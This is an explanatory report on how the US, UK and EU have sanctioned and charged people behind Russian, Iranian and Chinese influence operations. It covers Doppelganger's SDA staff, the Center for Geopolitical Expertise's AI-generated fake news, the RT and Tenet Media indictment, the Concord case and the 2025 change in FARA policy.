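### How many names the EU added on 16 November 2026

Published totals for that day differ. The Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) announced sanctions on 30 people and two entities, or 32 names, but Martin reported that the decision added 31.

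The EU sanctioned 30 people and two entities through two decisions. One added SDA, 24 of its employees, and six commentators and media figures to the list for Russia's destabilising activities. The other, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/2546* (2026), amended a separate regime for cyber-attacks to list NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that tries to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

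The Brussels Times reported that 111 people and 21 entities were now on the destabilisation list. This total includes SDA but not NoName057(16), although the article wrongly places all the day's sanctions under the same regime. The list had grown quickly since December 2025, when its numbering for people had reached only 59.

Fewer than 32 names were new to EU sanctions, because SDA had been under them since 2023.

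### The Center for Geopolitical Expertise and its AI server

The most detailed official allegation about AI in a sanctions case concerns the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow foundation that the Russian nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin founded in 2000. OFAC sanctioned the center and its director, Valery Korovin, on 31 December 2024.

According to the announcement, the center's staff worked directly with a GRU unit that oversees sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare against the West. Since at least 2024, a GRU officer affiliated with the center had directed Korovin and others to carry out influence operations against the American presidential election. The Treasury did not name the unit or the officer.

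The staff used generative AI to write false stories quickly, then spread them across a large network of sites that imitated news outlets. Publishing the same story on several sites created what the Treasury called "false corroboration". A reader who doubted the story on one site could find what looked like an independent report on another.

The center also built its own server to run the AI tools and store what they produced. The Treasury's explanation was that foreign hosting companies would have blocked the work. It alleged that the GRU helped pay for the following:

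- the building and upkeep of the server
- a network of at least 100 websites
- part of the rent for the apartment where the server stood

The money went to the center and to a group in the United States that the Treasury called "facilitators" but did not name. Korovin allegedly helped coordinate the payments to the facilitators and to his own employees.

An operation is harder to investigate when it runs an AI model on its own server. The FBI traced some of ANO Dialog's sites through records of accounts that its staff had opened with OpenAI. A group that runs a downloadable model itself has no such account, so no AI company can close its access, notice a pattern in its requests or give its records to a court. The operators still need web addresses and a way to pay people, so investigators can pursue those instead.

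The announcement also accused the center of manipulating a video to make baseless accusations against a 2024 vice-presidential candidate. This was probably a fake video in which a former student seemed to accuse Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate, of sexual assault, according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian and Iranian entities for interfering in presidential election*. The article adds that *The Washington Post* had found, using leaked intelligence documents, that the propagandist likely behind the video had the center's support and reported directly to Korovin.

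The Treasury published no documents to support its account of the server or the payments. The *Post*'s findings and the leaked data on Storm-1516 that Hock examined in 2026 both support the connection between the center and the false videos, but the rent and the server are harder to check from outside.

OFAC (2025) listed the center on four legal grounds. One was the center's own interference in an American election. The other three, under two further executive orders and a 2017 act of Congress, rested on its work for the GRU, which was already under sanctions. The center would therefore stay listed even if a later president ended the emergency over election interference. OFAC listed Korovin for interference and, separately, for leading the center, so it could keep him listed without proving which operations he had ordered.

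It was already illegal for the American helpers to take the GRU's money before the listing. The listing mattered because it publicly tied the center to the GRU. Anyone in the United States who took the center's money afterwards would find it harder to claim they thought they were working for an ordinary think tank.

Britain listed the center and Dugin in December 2025, for its support of Storm-1516's campaigns against Ukraine.

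### The Iranian organisation listed the same day

OFAC also listed the Tehran-based Cognitive Design Production Center, a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Treasury alleged that since at least 2023 the center had planned operations to inflame social and political tensions among American voters before the 2024 election.

The announcement accuses the Iranian organisation of planning operations but describes none that it carried out, and it mentions no video, website or payment. OFAC did not need to show more. It listed the Russian center for interfering in the election, whereas it listed the Iranian organisation only for belonging to or acting for the Revolutionary Guards, which were already under sanctions. The public therefore learned much less about what the Iranian organisation had done.

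### John Mark Dougan

OFAC's notice does not include Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff who worked with the center from Moscow. The EU listed him a year later, on 15 December 2025. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) states that he fled to Russia in 2016 and holds American and Russian nationality. It connects him to Storm-1516 and CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that spread invented stories and AI-generated deepfakes.

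The wording is cautious for a decision that freezes a person's assets. The decision describes Dougan as "publicly accused" of taking part in these operations. It cites unnamed Western authorities and investigative sources who link him to the GRU and the center, "suggesting" that he receives Russian support and direction. The Council was relying on other people's findings, as it often does. If Dougan sued, the Council would have to produce evidence for those findings. The leaked messages in which a GRU officer asked him to post stories would probably help.

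American officials do not appear to have sanctioned Dougan. His Russian nationality would probably allow OFAC to list him, but his American citizenship makes listing him riskier. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreigners outside the United States have no rights under the Constitution. Citizens keep theirs when they move abroad, so Dougan, unlike Korovin, could argue that a listing punished him for protected speech.

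Unlike sanctions, a criminal charge against an American who works for a foreign intelligence service would require proof of a specific offence.

### Listing writers and commenters

Britain's notice of 11 May 2026 shows how little detail the government has to give to list a junior employee. The FCDO used nearly the same sentence for each employee, changing the name and the job. Eight consecutive entries list people for "working as a social media commenter" at SDA, and none cites a particular comment, campaign or date.

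The entries also give little identifying information. Those for the eight commenters give a name, sex and nationality, and Russia as the address, but no date of birth or town. At least one of the commenters has a very common Russian surname. A bank checking its customers against the list could easily stop a payment to someone else with the same name, who would then have to prove that they had never worked for SDA.

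Britain imposed broader measures on these employees than on some of the officials it listed the same day over the deportation and indoctrination of Ukrainian children. Several of those officials received an asset freeze, a travel ban and restrictions on trusts and company directorships. The SDA staff received all of these plus the British internet restrictions. Internet restrictions make sense for people whose job is posting online, but a commenter normally posts as an invented person. A platform cannot block the content without knowing which personas the commenter runs, and the notice does not identify any.

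There is still a good argument for sanctioning commenters. They carry out the deception themselves by posing as French or German voters, and seizing domains does not stop them. Once governments have sanctioned a company's leaders, its staff are also the only people there whom governments have not yet tried to deter. A young translator who hopes to study or work in Europe may care more about a travel ban than Gambashidze does.

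The argument is weaker for support staff. The EU's list includes a system administrator and media monitors, whose daily tasks may have involved no deception. They kept the operation running, and the law allows governments to list people for that. But they face about the same penalty as someone who invented the stories, regardless of how much they knew.

Leaving the job may not be enough to get off the sanctions list. In its reasons for the listings, Britain states that each employee "is and has been" involved in destabilising Ukraine, and the regulations allow a listing for past involvement alone. A commenter who resigned would have to persuade the minister that keeping them on the list served no purpose. If Britain wants to encourage resignations, it would help to announce that employees who prove they have left can expect to be removed.

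The United States has also sanctioned junior people, though fewer of them. In September 2024, OFAC listed five employees of Emennet Pasargad, an Iranian cybersecurity company it had accused of trying to influence the 2020 election.

### How to challenge a listing

A person on the American list can ask OFAC to reconsider by arguing that the facts were wrong or that circumstances have changed. If OFAC refuses, the person can sue. Judges review whether OFAC had a reasonable basis for its decision but don't decide the facts afresh. They can read classified evidence that the person never sees. The Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska lost such a case on appeal in 2022.

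In Britain, a sanctioned person first asks the minister to revoke the listing and can then go to the High Court. In the EU, they can write to the Council or sue in the General Court, normally within about two months. EU judges examine the evidence more closely than American judges do. The Council must give reasons specific enough for the person to answer, and support at least one of them with a sufficiently solid factual basis.

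The Council sometimes loses in court. In 2023 the General Court annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed Russia's best-known troll factory. The Council had relied on her links to her son's businesses but could not prove its claim that she still owned a company. Winning a case does not always end the sanctions, though. In 2024 the same court annulled the original listings of the bankers Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, but both stayed under sanctions because the Council had renewed their listings in later decisions that the judgments did not cover.

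Doppelganger's operators do not appear to have challenged their sanctions listings in court. A claimant has to hire a European or American lawyer and answer questions about their work, and an SDA writer with no money in the West would gain little by winning.

### Whether sanctions are punishment without trial

A listing can freeze someone's savings, stop them from travelling and ruin their reputation, all on suspicion. Governments reply that a listing is preventive. They freeze property but do not confiscate it, they can reverse the decision, and courts can review it. The Treasury said in its December 2024 announcement that the ultimate goal of sanctions is "not to punish", but to change behaviour.

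Yet in its announcement the same day, the State Department spoke of "promoting accountability" for those who attempt to undermine trust in democracy, which sounds much closer to punishment. A sanction that has no end date and is based partly on what someone did years ago is also hard to distinguish from a penalty while it lasts. The argument that sanctions are preventive is convincing for a company that is still at work, as SDA was in 2026, but less so for a former employee whom nobody has offered a way off the list.

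British courts have accepted the government's argument even when sanctions severely affect the person listed. In July 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the listing of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman connected to the oligarch Roman Abramovich. The majority gave ministers wide discretion and reasoned that sanctions work through their combined effect, so a government need not prove that listing one person will change Russian policy. Lord Leggatt dissented, finding that the government had not justified treating a man who had broken no law so harshly. The majority's reasoning would also protect the listing of a commenter whose own posts had no measurable influence.

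Russia goes further and denies the facts. When Britain listed 24 people and entities in July 2026 over cyber and hybrid operations, Russia's embassy in London called the sanctions "unlawful" and the allegations unsubstantiated, according to The Straits Times' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026). The second objection is unconvincing for SDA, because the FBI has published the company's own plans and its leader's notes. It is stronger for the junior staff, because Britain has published little about them beyond their job titles.

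### Sanctions for what people say

Sanctions raise a more serious problem for freedom of expression in Europe than in the United States, because the EU openly lists people for their opinions. The decision that covered Dougan also listed 11 other people. Three were GRU officers accused of cyber-attacks. Five were analysts and managers connected with the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian forum that Putin attends. In its reasons for listing these five, the Council dwelt on what they had written and said in public. One had suggested a "demonstrative nuclear explosion" to frighten the West.

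The decision also listed Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels. According to the Council, he was a regular guest on pro-Russian programmes and accused Ukraine of orchestrating its own invasion in order to join NATO. In its published reasons, the Council called him a "mouthpiece" but did not allege that he took Russian money, followed orders or hid who he was. Baud stated his opinions under his own name, and his listing is therefore far harder to defend than that of Dougan, who allegedly ran disguised websites for a foreign intelligence agency.

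In practice, EU sanctions are harsher on an open commentator living in the EU than on a covert operator outside it. A sanctioned man who lives in Brussels needs official permission to draw on his own bank account for food and rent, while a sanctioned SDA employee in Moscow may notice no effect until he or she travels abroad.

European courts have mostly upheld sanctions on propaganda. In 2017 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by Dmitry Kiselyov, the head of a Russian state news agency. It accepted that the sanctions restricted his freedom of expression but found the restriction justified, partly because Putin had appointed him to his post by decree. In 2022 it upheld the EU's ban on RT's French channel. In March 2025 it dismissed a challenge by Dutch internet providers to rules requiring them to block RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet.

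All three cases concerned Russian state media or the head of a state outlet. The reasoning extends fairly easily to SDA, which worked for the Kremlin, but it does not settle what the EU may do to a private commentator with no proven connection to the Russian government.

In July 2022, Britain put Graham Phillips, a British video blogger who made pro-Russian films in occupied parts of Ukraine, on its Russia sanctions list. The High Court ruled in January 2024 that the listing interfered with his freedom of expression but was proportionate. Phillips had also published an interview with Aiden Aslin, a captured British fighter who was in handcuffs, so judges could reach a different result for someone who only gave opinions in a studio.

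The EU has continued to list people with a public profile. Euronews' *An influencer, a PR specialist and a bishop* (2026) describes a June 2026 list of ten people and one entity. The November list also included Yurii Podoliaka, a military blogger who the EU says had raised more than a billion roubles (about $12 million) for Russian forces. Fundraising for an army is a clearer ground for sanctions than commentary about a war. The Council could answer much of the criticism by listing people only on evidence of such conduct.

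### What a listing can do to people without Western assets

Few SDA employees are likely to have savings in London or New York, so there may be nothing to freeze. A listing works mainly by making others unwilling to deal with them. A bank in Turkey or the Gulf may refuse a listed customer to avoid losing its American business, even though its own country has no sanctions on Russia. OFAC's entries for Korovin and his center include an explicit warning to foreign banks about this risk.

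Sanctions also support other tools, as they did in the domain seizures. Governments have published little about whether sanctions listings have made influence operations harder to run.

### American listings since January 2025

OFAC listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise less than three weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. It does not appear to have sanctioned anyone since then for a covert Russian influence operation, or to have removed the Doppelganger companies from its list.

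OFAC sanctioned AEZA Group in July 2025, four months before Britain did. It accused the hosting company of serving ransomware gangs and data thieves but made no accusation about propaganda, whereas Britain listed AEZA for hosting SDA's campaigns. The asset freezes are similar, and American companies may not deal with AEZA, whatever OFAC's reason for listing it.

The United States increasingly disputes European measures against disinformation. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Amid this disagreement, Britain and the EU now issue most new sanctions listings.

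### Ukraine's short list

SDA attacks Ukraine more often than any other country. Ukraine's official sanctions register nevertheless lists only two of the company's staff, according to *Банка тушкованки з прапорцем* ("A can of stew with a little flag"), a November 2026 opinion piece by Manandise, the president of a European research centre.

The title refers to a hoax from January 2024. After a Russian military plane crashed in the Belgorod region, Kremlin officials and their contractor's staff met in Moscow to discuss what false stories they could tell about it. They invented one for the widows of Ukrainian soldiers, in which a recruitment office sent them a can of stew with a flag as compensation. The story was online three days later.

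Manandise asks why Ukraine does not punish the people who make such fakes. Ukrainian sanctions might have little practical effect, since a Russian propagandist is unlikely to keep money in Ukraine or plan to visit during the war. But Ukraine regularly asks its allies to adopt sanctions, and a request to sanction an SDA employee would be more persuasive if Ukraine had already sanctioned that person.

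## Charging named people

Britain can freeze an SDA employee's assets with a one-sentence description of what that person did, but a prosecutor has to accuse each defendant of a specific crime and be ready to prove it. American prosecutors have nevertheless charged more than 50 people over foreign influence operations since 2018. Nearly all of them are abroad and unlikely ever to appear in court.

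### What prosecutors gain and risk

Charging someone lets prosecutors publish evidence. An indictment needs only a short statement of the essential facts, but in influence cases prosecutors usually write much more, quoting private messages and bank records. Outsiders can check some of those details, which they can rarely do with a sanctions notice.

Once a grand jury has indicted someone, a judge can also issue an arrest warrant, and the United States can ask other countries to detain and extradite that person. Filing charges in time satisfies the statute of limitations, so a defendant in her twenties may have to avoid many countries for decades.

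Legal pressure reaches helpers in the United States sooner, because investigators can search their homes and prosecutors can offer them leniency in return for testimony. In 2022 prosecutors charged Aleksandr Ionov, a Moscow activist, with running an influence campaign through American political groups. He stayed in Russia, but in September 2024 a Florida jury convicted three of his American contacts of conspiring to act as Russian agents. It acquitted them of the more serious charge of acting as agents.

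The main risk is disclosure. If a defendant appears in court, prosecutors must hand over evidence that matters to the defence, including anything that suggests innocence. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve summaries in place of secret documents, but prosecutors cannot convict someone on evidence the jury never sees. If an intelligence agency refuses to release a crucial item, prosecutors may have to drop the case. This may be one reason nobody has charged the unnamed RT employees and FSB officer in the Meliorator case.

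If the defendant does not appear in court, the case can remain open indefinitely. Justice Department policy is to charge people only when prosecutors believe the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict them, but without a trial nobody tests that judgement. The defendant usually cannot contest the charge without surrendering.

### RT's money in Tennessee

On 4 September 2024, the Justice Department announced the Doppelganger seizures and unsealed an indictment of two RT employees in Moscow, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva. Prosecutors accused them of secretly funding and directing a Tennessee video company. The indictment does not name the company or its founders, but *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* (Bridgman, Abrahams and colleagues, 2024) identifies them as Tenet Media and two Canadians, Lauren Chen and her husband, Liam Donovan.

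Chen had already worked for RT. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024), she billed RT's parent organisation for about 217 videos in 2021 and early 2022, and published most of them on her own YouTube channels without mentioning RT. RT's website listed her as a contributor, but none of her articles there disclosed that RT had paid her to write them. In December 2022 she began working for a supposed investor named Eduard Grigoriann. Grigoriann and the three assistants who wrote to her on his behalf were fake personas.

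The assistants asked Chen to recruit well-known commentators. One wanted about $5 million a year, and another wanted $100,000 for each weekly episode. Chen warned that advertising and sponsorship would hardly cover such fees, but the assistants told her to go ahead, which suggests that profit was not the aim.

One of the commentators asked for information about Grigoriann. Chen passed on a one-page profile describing him as a finance professional who had held senior posts at a multinational bank. The bank's American affiliate has no record of him. The commentator signed a contract for $400,000 a month plus a $100,000 signing bonus, and made about 130 videos.

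The deception was careless. One assistant repeatedly misspelled his employer's surname. Grigoriann, who was supposed to be in Paris, went by Moscow time and joined a video call an hour early, then searched Google for "time in Paris". Prosecutors also quote private messages in which Chen and Donovan called their investors "the Russians".

Tenet launched publicly in November 2023. Kalashnikov posed as an outside editor, while Afanasyeva used the names Helena Shudra and Victoria Pesti. The Shudra account's email address combined part of Afanasyeva's surname, a form of her first name and her birth year. In the first half of 2024, Afanasyeva sent the staff about 841 video clips, which they routinely published. After terrorists attacked a Moscow concert hall that March, she asked for a commentator who would focus on "the Ukraine/U.S. angle", although ISIS had claimed responsibility. Chen found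 one who was happy to cover that angle.

Between October 2023 and August 2024, Tenet received about $9.7 million, nearly 90% of the money paid into its account, from shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. One transfer of $318,800 was labeled as a purchase of iPhones. Tenet passed about $8.7 million to the production companies of three commentators.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, the company posted almost 2,000 videos that drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. That is about 8,000 views per video, at roughly 60 cents per view, not counting views on the other platforms where Tenet published.

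The indictment never mentions AI. RT invented an investor and some editors, but the presenters were real people whose audiences already trusted them. Bridgman and colleagues found that Russia had picked divisive and pro-Russian voices and given them more money, but found no evidence that Tenet had influenced Canadian politicians.

Several of the commentators have said they were victims who knew nothing of the Russian money. In the indictment, prosecutors describe two of them as having been deceived. Chen denies that Tenet produced Russian propaganda and has said that its content reflected its creators' sincere beliefs. That may well be true of much of it, but sincerity is not a defence to these charges, which concern who paid for and directed the work.

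### What the two counts require

The first count is conspiracy to violate FARA, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors allege that Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva caused Tenet and its founders to act as RT's agents without registering.

FARA generally covers work done inside the United States, so an operation run entirely from Moscow would be hard to prosecute under it, even if it used software to create fake American personas. By paying a company in Tennessee, RT gave prosecutors an agent inside the country. *Two Russian Media Operatives Indicted for Conspiracy to Violate FARA* (2024), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the law reaches well beyond lobbying and includes publicity work for a foreign client.

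As with sanctions, the violation has to be wilful. The invented investor shows that the defendants were hiding RT's role, but they could claim that they only wanted to avoid scaring off commentators and had never heard of FARA. RT itself knew the law, because the company that ran its American channel had registered under it in 2017 at the Justice Department's insistence, but prosecutors would still have to show what these two employees knew.

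The second count, conspiracy to commit money laundering, carries up to 20 years. Prosecutors used the same theory as in the domain seizures, but here the underlying crime is the FARA violation. The laundering count would therefore probably fail if a jury rejected the FARA theory. A sanctions charge would have been difficult because RT's parent company was not yet under American sanctions when it made the payments.

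All the transfers passed through a bank in Manhattan, which helped prosecutors in New York bring a case about a company in Tennessee.

### The founders and the state of the case

About 30 FBI agents searched Chen and Donovan's house in Nashville on the day of the announcement, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026). They seized the couple's devices and froze their bank accounts. YouTube removed Tenet's channel and four others linked to Chen, and Tenet closed. Chen and Donovan lost their right to work in the United States and left.

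Prosecutors have not charged either of them. Several former federal prosecutors told the Columbia Journalism Review that they found this strange, given the couple's part in the alleged scheme. Some speculated that the evidence was too weak, and another that Chen had received immunity in return for information. Nobody outside the investigation appears to know the reason. The messages about "the Russians" suggest that the founders knew roughly where the money came from, but to convict them, prosecutors would also have to prove that they knew their failure to register was unlawful.

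On Christmas Day 2025 Chen announced that she and Donovan were back in Nashville. The Bulwark's *Trump Admin Scores Visa for Founder of Russian Propaganda Outlet* reports that she thanked Joe Rittenhouse, a State Department adviser who had worked on a Trump campaign. Rittenhouse wrote that they could not have returned without new leadership at the White House, FBI and other agencies, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump administration readmits Canadian founders of right-wing Russian-funded media outlet* (2025). In April 2026 Chen attended the White House Easter Egg Roll and announced a new online show.

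No court has found that Chen or Donovan broke the law, so officials were free to readmit them. But readmitting them weakens one of the main reasons for charging operators abroad, which is to deter local helpers from taking the operators' money. The couple lost their business and spent more than a year outside the country. Senior officials then helped them return while the charges against their alleged funders were still pending.

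In June 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review described the case as open "but in paralysis". Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and nobody appears to have reported an arrest since.

### The Internet Research Agency charges

The RT indictment followed a case that had gone badly for prosecutors. In February 2018 Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, obtained an indictment of 13 Russians and three companies. Twelve had worked for the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake American social media accounts. The thirteenth was Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Putin who allegedly funded the agency through the other two accused companies, Concord Management and Consulting and Concord Catering.

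The agency did by hand much of what Meliorator later automated. According to the US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, the agency had more than 80 people targeting American audiences in July 2016. They used stolen or invented identities, bought political advertisements and paid unwitting Americans to stage rallies. After the election, they organised rallies in New York for and against the president-elect on the same day.

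The indictment had eight counts. All the defendants faced a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The agency and some of its staff also faced charges of fraud and identity theft. These charges are easier to explain to a jury because the victims were real people and banks.

"Defrauding the United States" can mean using deceit to obstruct a government agency's lawful work, even if no money is involved. Prosecutors argued that the defendants had hidden their identities from the agencies that enforce the rules on foreign election spending, foreign agents and visas. This argument let prosecutors charge the whole operation at once without asking a jury to decide whether any particular post was illegal.

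Richard Pinedo, a Californian, did go to prison in a related case. He had sold bank account numbers online, some of which the Russians used, and he received a six-month sentence after pleading guilty to identity fraud. Prosecutors did not accuse him of knowing who his customers were.

### How Concord fought the charge without risking arrest

Concord Management was the only defendant to appear. It hired the law firm Reed Smith and pleaded not guilty in May 2018. Prigozhin remained in Russia.

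Concord's lawyers argued that no American law makes it a crime to interfere in an election by posting political opinions under a false name. Judge Dabney Friedrich rejected the argument that November, ruling that conspiring to obstruct government agencies through deceit could be a crime even if the defendants had not violated election or foreign agent laws. The ruling supported a theory that prosecutors might use again, and they obtained it only because Concord had contested the charge.

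The case against the company also limited what officials could say in public. In 2019 Friedrich found that Mueller's published report and the attorney general's comments on it had wrongly linked the defendants to the Russian government, which the indictment had not done. Such comments could have prejudiced a jury. The government wanted to use the case to inform Americans about Russian interference, but it also had to protect the defendant's right to a fair trial.

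The most serious dispute was over the evidence. Prosecutors gave Concord's lawyers a large amount of it, under an order restricting who could see the sensitive material. In October 2018 a Twitter account claimed to have hacked the "Mueller probe's database" and linked to a set of files. More than 1,000 of the files matched evidence that prosecutors had handed over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mueller probe files were ‘altered,’ leaked in Russian disinformation effort, prosecutors say* (2019). Someone had mixed them with junk, apparently to make the investigation look weak.

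The leaked files were not sensitive, and many showed memes that were already public. But they carried identifiers from the evidence given to the defence, so they had probably come through Concord's side. The FBI found no sign that anyone had hacked Mueller's office. Prosecutors did not publicly establish who leaked the files.

Concord then asked to show the sensitive evidence to Prigozhin in Russia. Its lawyers had a reasonable argument, since a company can hardly prepare a defence if the man who runs it cannot see the evidence against it. Prosecutors replied that the material could expose investigative methods, cooperating witnesses and people they had not yet charged. Prigozhin was also a defendant and could have sought access by surrendering.

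Concord was much less willing to take part when the court required something of it. Its lawyers argued that the court could not make a foreign company produce records held abroad. Prosecutors believed that Concord later withheld relevant documents and that a declaration signed by Prigozhin contained false statements, according to their motion, excerpted in emptywheel's *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War Against DOJ* (2020).

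On 16 March 2020, weeks before the trial was due to start, the Justice Department asked to drop the charge against both Concord companies. Friedrich dismissed it the same day with prejudice, which means prosecutors cannot bring it again. Prosecutors wrote in the motion that Concord had "no exposure to meaningful punishment" (quoted in Jurecic, 2020, *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm*).

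Prosecutors cited Concord's conduct as one reason for dropping the case. They also told the judge that a decision about classified material had reduced the evidence they could use at trial, Courthouse News reported. They put the details in a secret addendum, so outsiders cannot tell whether they dropped a strong case to protect intelligence or a case that had become too weak to win.

The charges against the Internet Research Agency and the individuals remained. Prigozhin said in February 2023 that he had founded and financed the agency. He died in a plane crash that August without facing trial.

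### Why charging a company is different

A person who wants to see the prosecution's evidence normally has to come to court and risk prison, and judges can refuse to hear motions from a fugitive. But a company cannot be arrested, and American rules let it appear through a lawyer. If it is convicted, it faces a fine, which the government may be unable to collect if the company has no American assets.

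Concord could therefore demand evidence at little risk to itself. The blogger at emptywheel expected prosecutors to become more cautious about charging foreign companies alongside their officers. The RT indictment fits that prediction. Prosecutors described ten foreign shell companies but charged neither them nor RT's parent organisation. They have not explained why, and may simply have seen no benefit in convicting companies that existed mainly on paper.

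Prosecutors still risk having to disclose evidence when they charge only individuals. If Afanasyeva surrendered in New York, they would owe her evidence too. But she would have to risk a long prison sentence to get it, whereas Concord's owner could stay in St Petersburg and have his lawyers report to him.

Prosecutors can also reduce the risk by building a case on evidence they can safely disclose. The RT indictment relies heavily on bank transfers, emails and chat messages, much of which American companies could supply under a court order. A defendant would learn little from such records about how American intelligence works.

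### Chinese police and Iranian hackers

American prosecutors have also charged people in China and Iran over influence operations. Most of these cases are based on allegations of threats or hacking, which are crimes no matter who commits them.

| Announced | Accused | Main charges | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 13 Russians and three companies | Conspiracy to defraud the United States, bank and wire fraud, identity theft | Charge against two companies dropped; no trial |
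| November 2021 | Two Iranian contractors | Voter intimidation, threats, hacking | No trial |
| April 2023 | 34 Chinese police officers | Conspiracy to send threats and to harass | No trial |
| September 2024 | Two RT employees | Conspiracy to violate FARA and to launder money | No trial |
| September 2024 | Three Iranians linked to the Revolutionary Guards | Hacking, identity theft, wire fraud, support for a terrorist organisation | No trial |

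The 2021 case concerned Seyyed Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian, who worked for the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad. Prosecutors allege that before the 2020 election the two men took data on more than 100,000 voters from a state election website. They allege that the men then emailed Democratic voters in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, threatening to hurt them unless they voted for Donald Trump, and spread a video that falsely showed someone hacking into voter systems to cast fraudulent ballots. Sending a threatening email is a crime for Americans too, so prosecutors could charge the men without relying on their link to Iran.

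The Chinese officers belonged to the Ministry of Public Security's 912 Special Project Working Group. According to an FBI agent's complaint, they ran thousands of fake accounts to spread Chinese government views on subjects such as the origins of Covid-19 and the killing of George Floyd. They also threatened Chinese dissidents in the United States and disrupted an online pro-democracy meeting with loud music and abuse.

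The charges concerned the threats and harassment. The propaganda helped prosecutors show how the unit worked, but posting praise of Beijing under an invented name would have been much harder to prosecute. FARA would have been a poor fit because the officers were in China. The case began with a criminal complaint, which a judge approves based on an investigator's sworn statement, rather than a grand jury indictment.

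In September 2024 prosecutors charged three Iranians with hacking into the accounts of people connected to Trump's presidential campaign. The men allegedly offered stolen campaign documents to journalists and to people associated with President Biden's campaign. The alleged crimes lay in how the men obtained the documents, so the case would be just as strong if the documents were genuine. Prosecutors could add a terrorism charge because the United States had listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation in 2019, but they have no equivalent charge against someone who works for Russia's GRU.

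Unlike the cases against the Chinese officers and the Iranians, the RT case depends on whether an American helper registered as a foreign agent. That left similar prosecutions more vulnerable when the Justice Department changed its policy on FARA.

### The change of policy in February 2025

On 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi told prosecutors in a memo to bring criminal charges under FARA and a related law on agents of foreign governments only for conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" by foreign government actors. The department's FARA staff were to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. The memo also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017 to investigate covert foreign campaigns and share information about them with technology companies.

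Bondi's stated reasons were to free resources for more urgent priorities and to end what she called the risk of "further weaponization" and abuse of prosecutors' discretion. Many Republicans believed that the FBI had used its contacts with social media companies to suppress lawful conservative speech.

Republicans and others also had older complaints about FARA. Its wording is so broad that charities and journalists with foreign funding have struggled to tell whether it applies to them. Prosecutors had also lost prominent cases over undisclosed foreign work. Juries acquitted Gregory Craig, a Democratic lawyer, in 2019 and Thomas Barrack, a friend of Trump, in 2022. Civil enforcement is a sensible way to deal with a consultant who has misunderstood the rules.

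Letters and civil suits are a poor way to deal with "Helena Shudra". The department can use them only if it knows whom to address, and an operator who has invented a name to avoid registering will not register when asked. Investigators usually need a search warrant to discover who the client is, and a judge will issue one only if there is reason to suspect a crime.

Critics focused on the loss of expertise. John Keller, a former prosecutor who oversaw the Justice Department's work on threats to election workers, told the Columbia Journalism Review that there was now "a gaping kind of vacuum" in federal election security. Another former prosecutor called the change on FARA an invitation to corruption and foreign meddling. An attorney general cannot repeal a law, and people who work for foreign clients must still register, so the Columbia Journalism Review overstates the change when it writes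 that Bondi moved to "dissolve" FARA.

Prosecutors could also plausibly cite the memo's wording either to justify charges in a case like RT's or to decline them. Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva worked for a state-controlled broadcaster, used false names and moved money through shell companies, which resembles the work of an intelligence service. But they recruited commentators and obtained no secrets.

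### Charges since the change

In August 2025 prosecutors applied the memo to a case they had inherited, dropping two foreign-agent counts against Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman accused of taking money from an Azerbaijani company and a Mexican bank. They kept the bribery charges, but Trump pardoned him that December.

Prosecutors also pursued other inherited cases. In October 2025 Yaoning Sun, a Californian charged the previous year, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. His work included publishing pro-Beijing material on a news website for Chinese Americans. In December the trial of Linda Sun, a former aide to New York's governor accused of secretly serving the Chinese government, ended without a verdict because the jury could not agree.

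New cases have included conduct much closer to espionage. In July 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with working for China's Ministry of State Security, partly by trying to recruit members of the US Navy. That December they announced charges against Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian woman accused of helping NoName057(16) and another pro-Russian hacking group attack computer systems.

American prosecutors do not appear to have announced charges since February 2025 against anyone abroad for running a covert online propaganda operation.

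## Why the accused almost never stand trial

American prosecutors have charged 51 people over four of the eight operations in this table, and none of the 51 has stood trial. Prosecutors have announced no charges over the other four.

| Operation | Exposed | Infrastructure seized | People sanctioned | People charged | Arrested | Tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak election recording | September 2023 (maker unknown) | None known | None | None known | None known | None |
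| Meliorator | July 2024 | 2 domains | None known for this operation | None known | None known | None |
| Doppelganger | 2022 | 32 domains | About 70 | None known | None known | None |
| Center for Geopolitical Expertise and Storm-1516 | 2024 | None known | At least 3 | None known | None known | None |
| RT's funding of Tenet Media | September 2024 | None known | 6 | 2 | None known | None |
| Internet Research Agency | By 2015 | None known | 13 | 13, and three companies | None known | None |
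| Emennet Pasargad | 2020 | None known | At least 5 | 2 | None known | None |
| China's 912 group | 2023 | None known | None known | 34 | None known | None |

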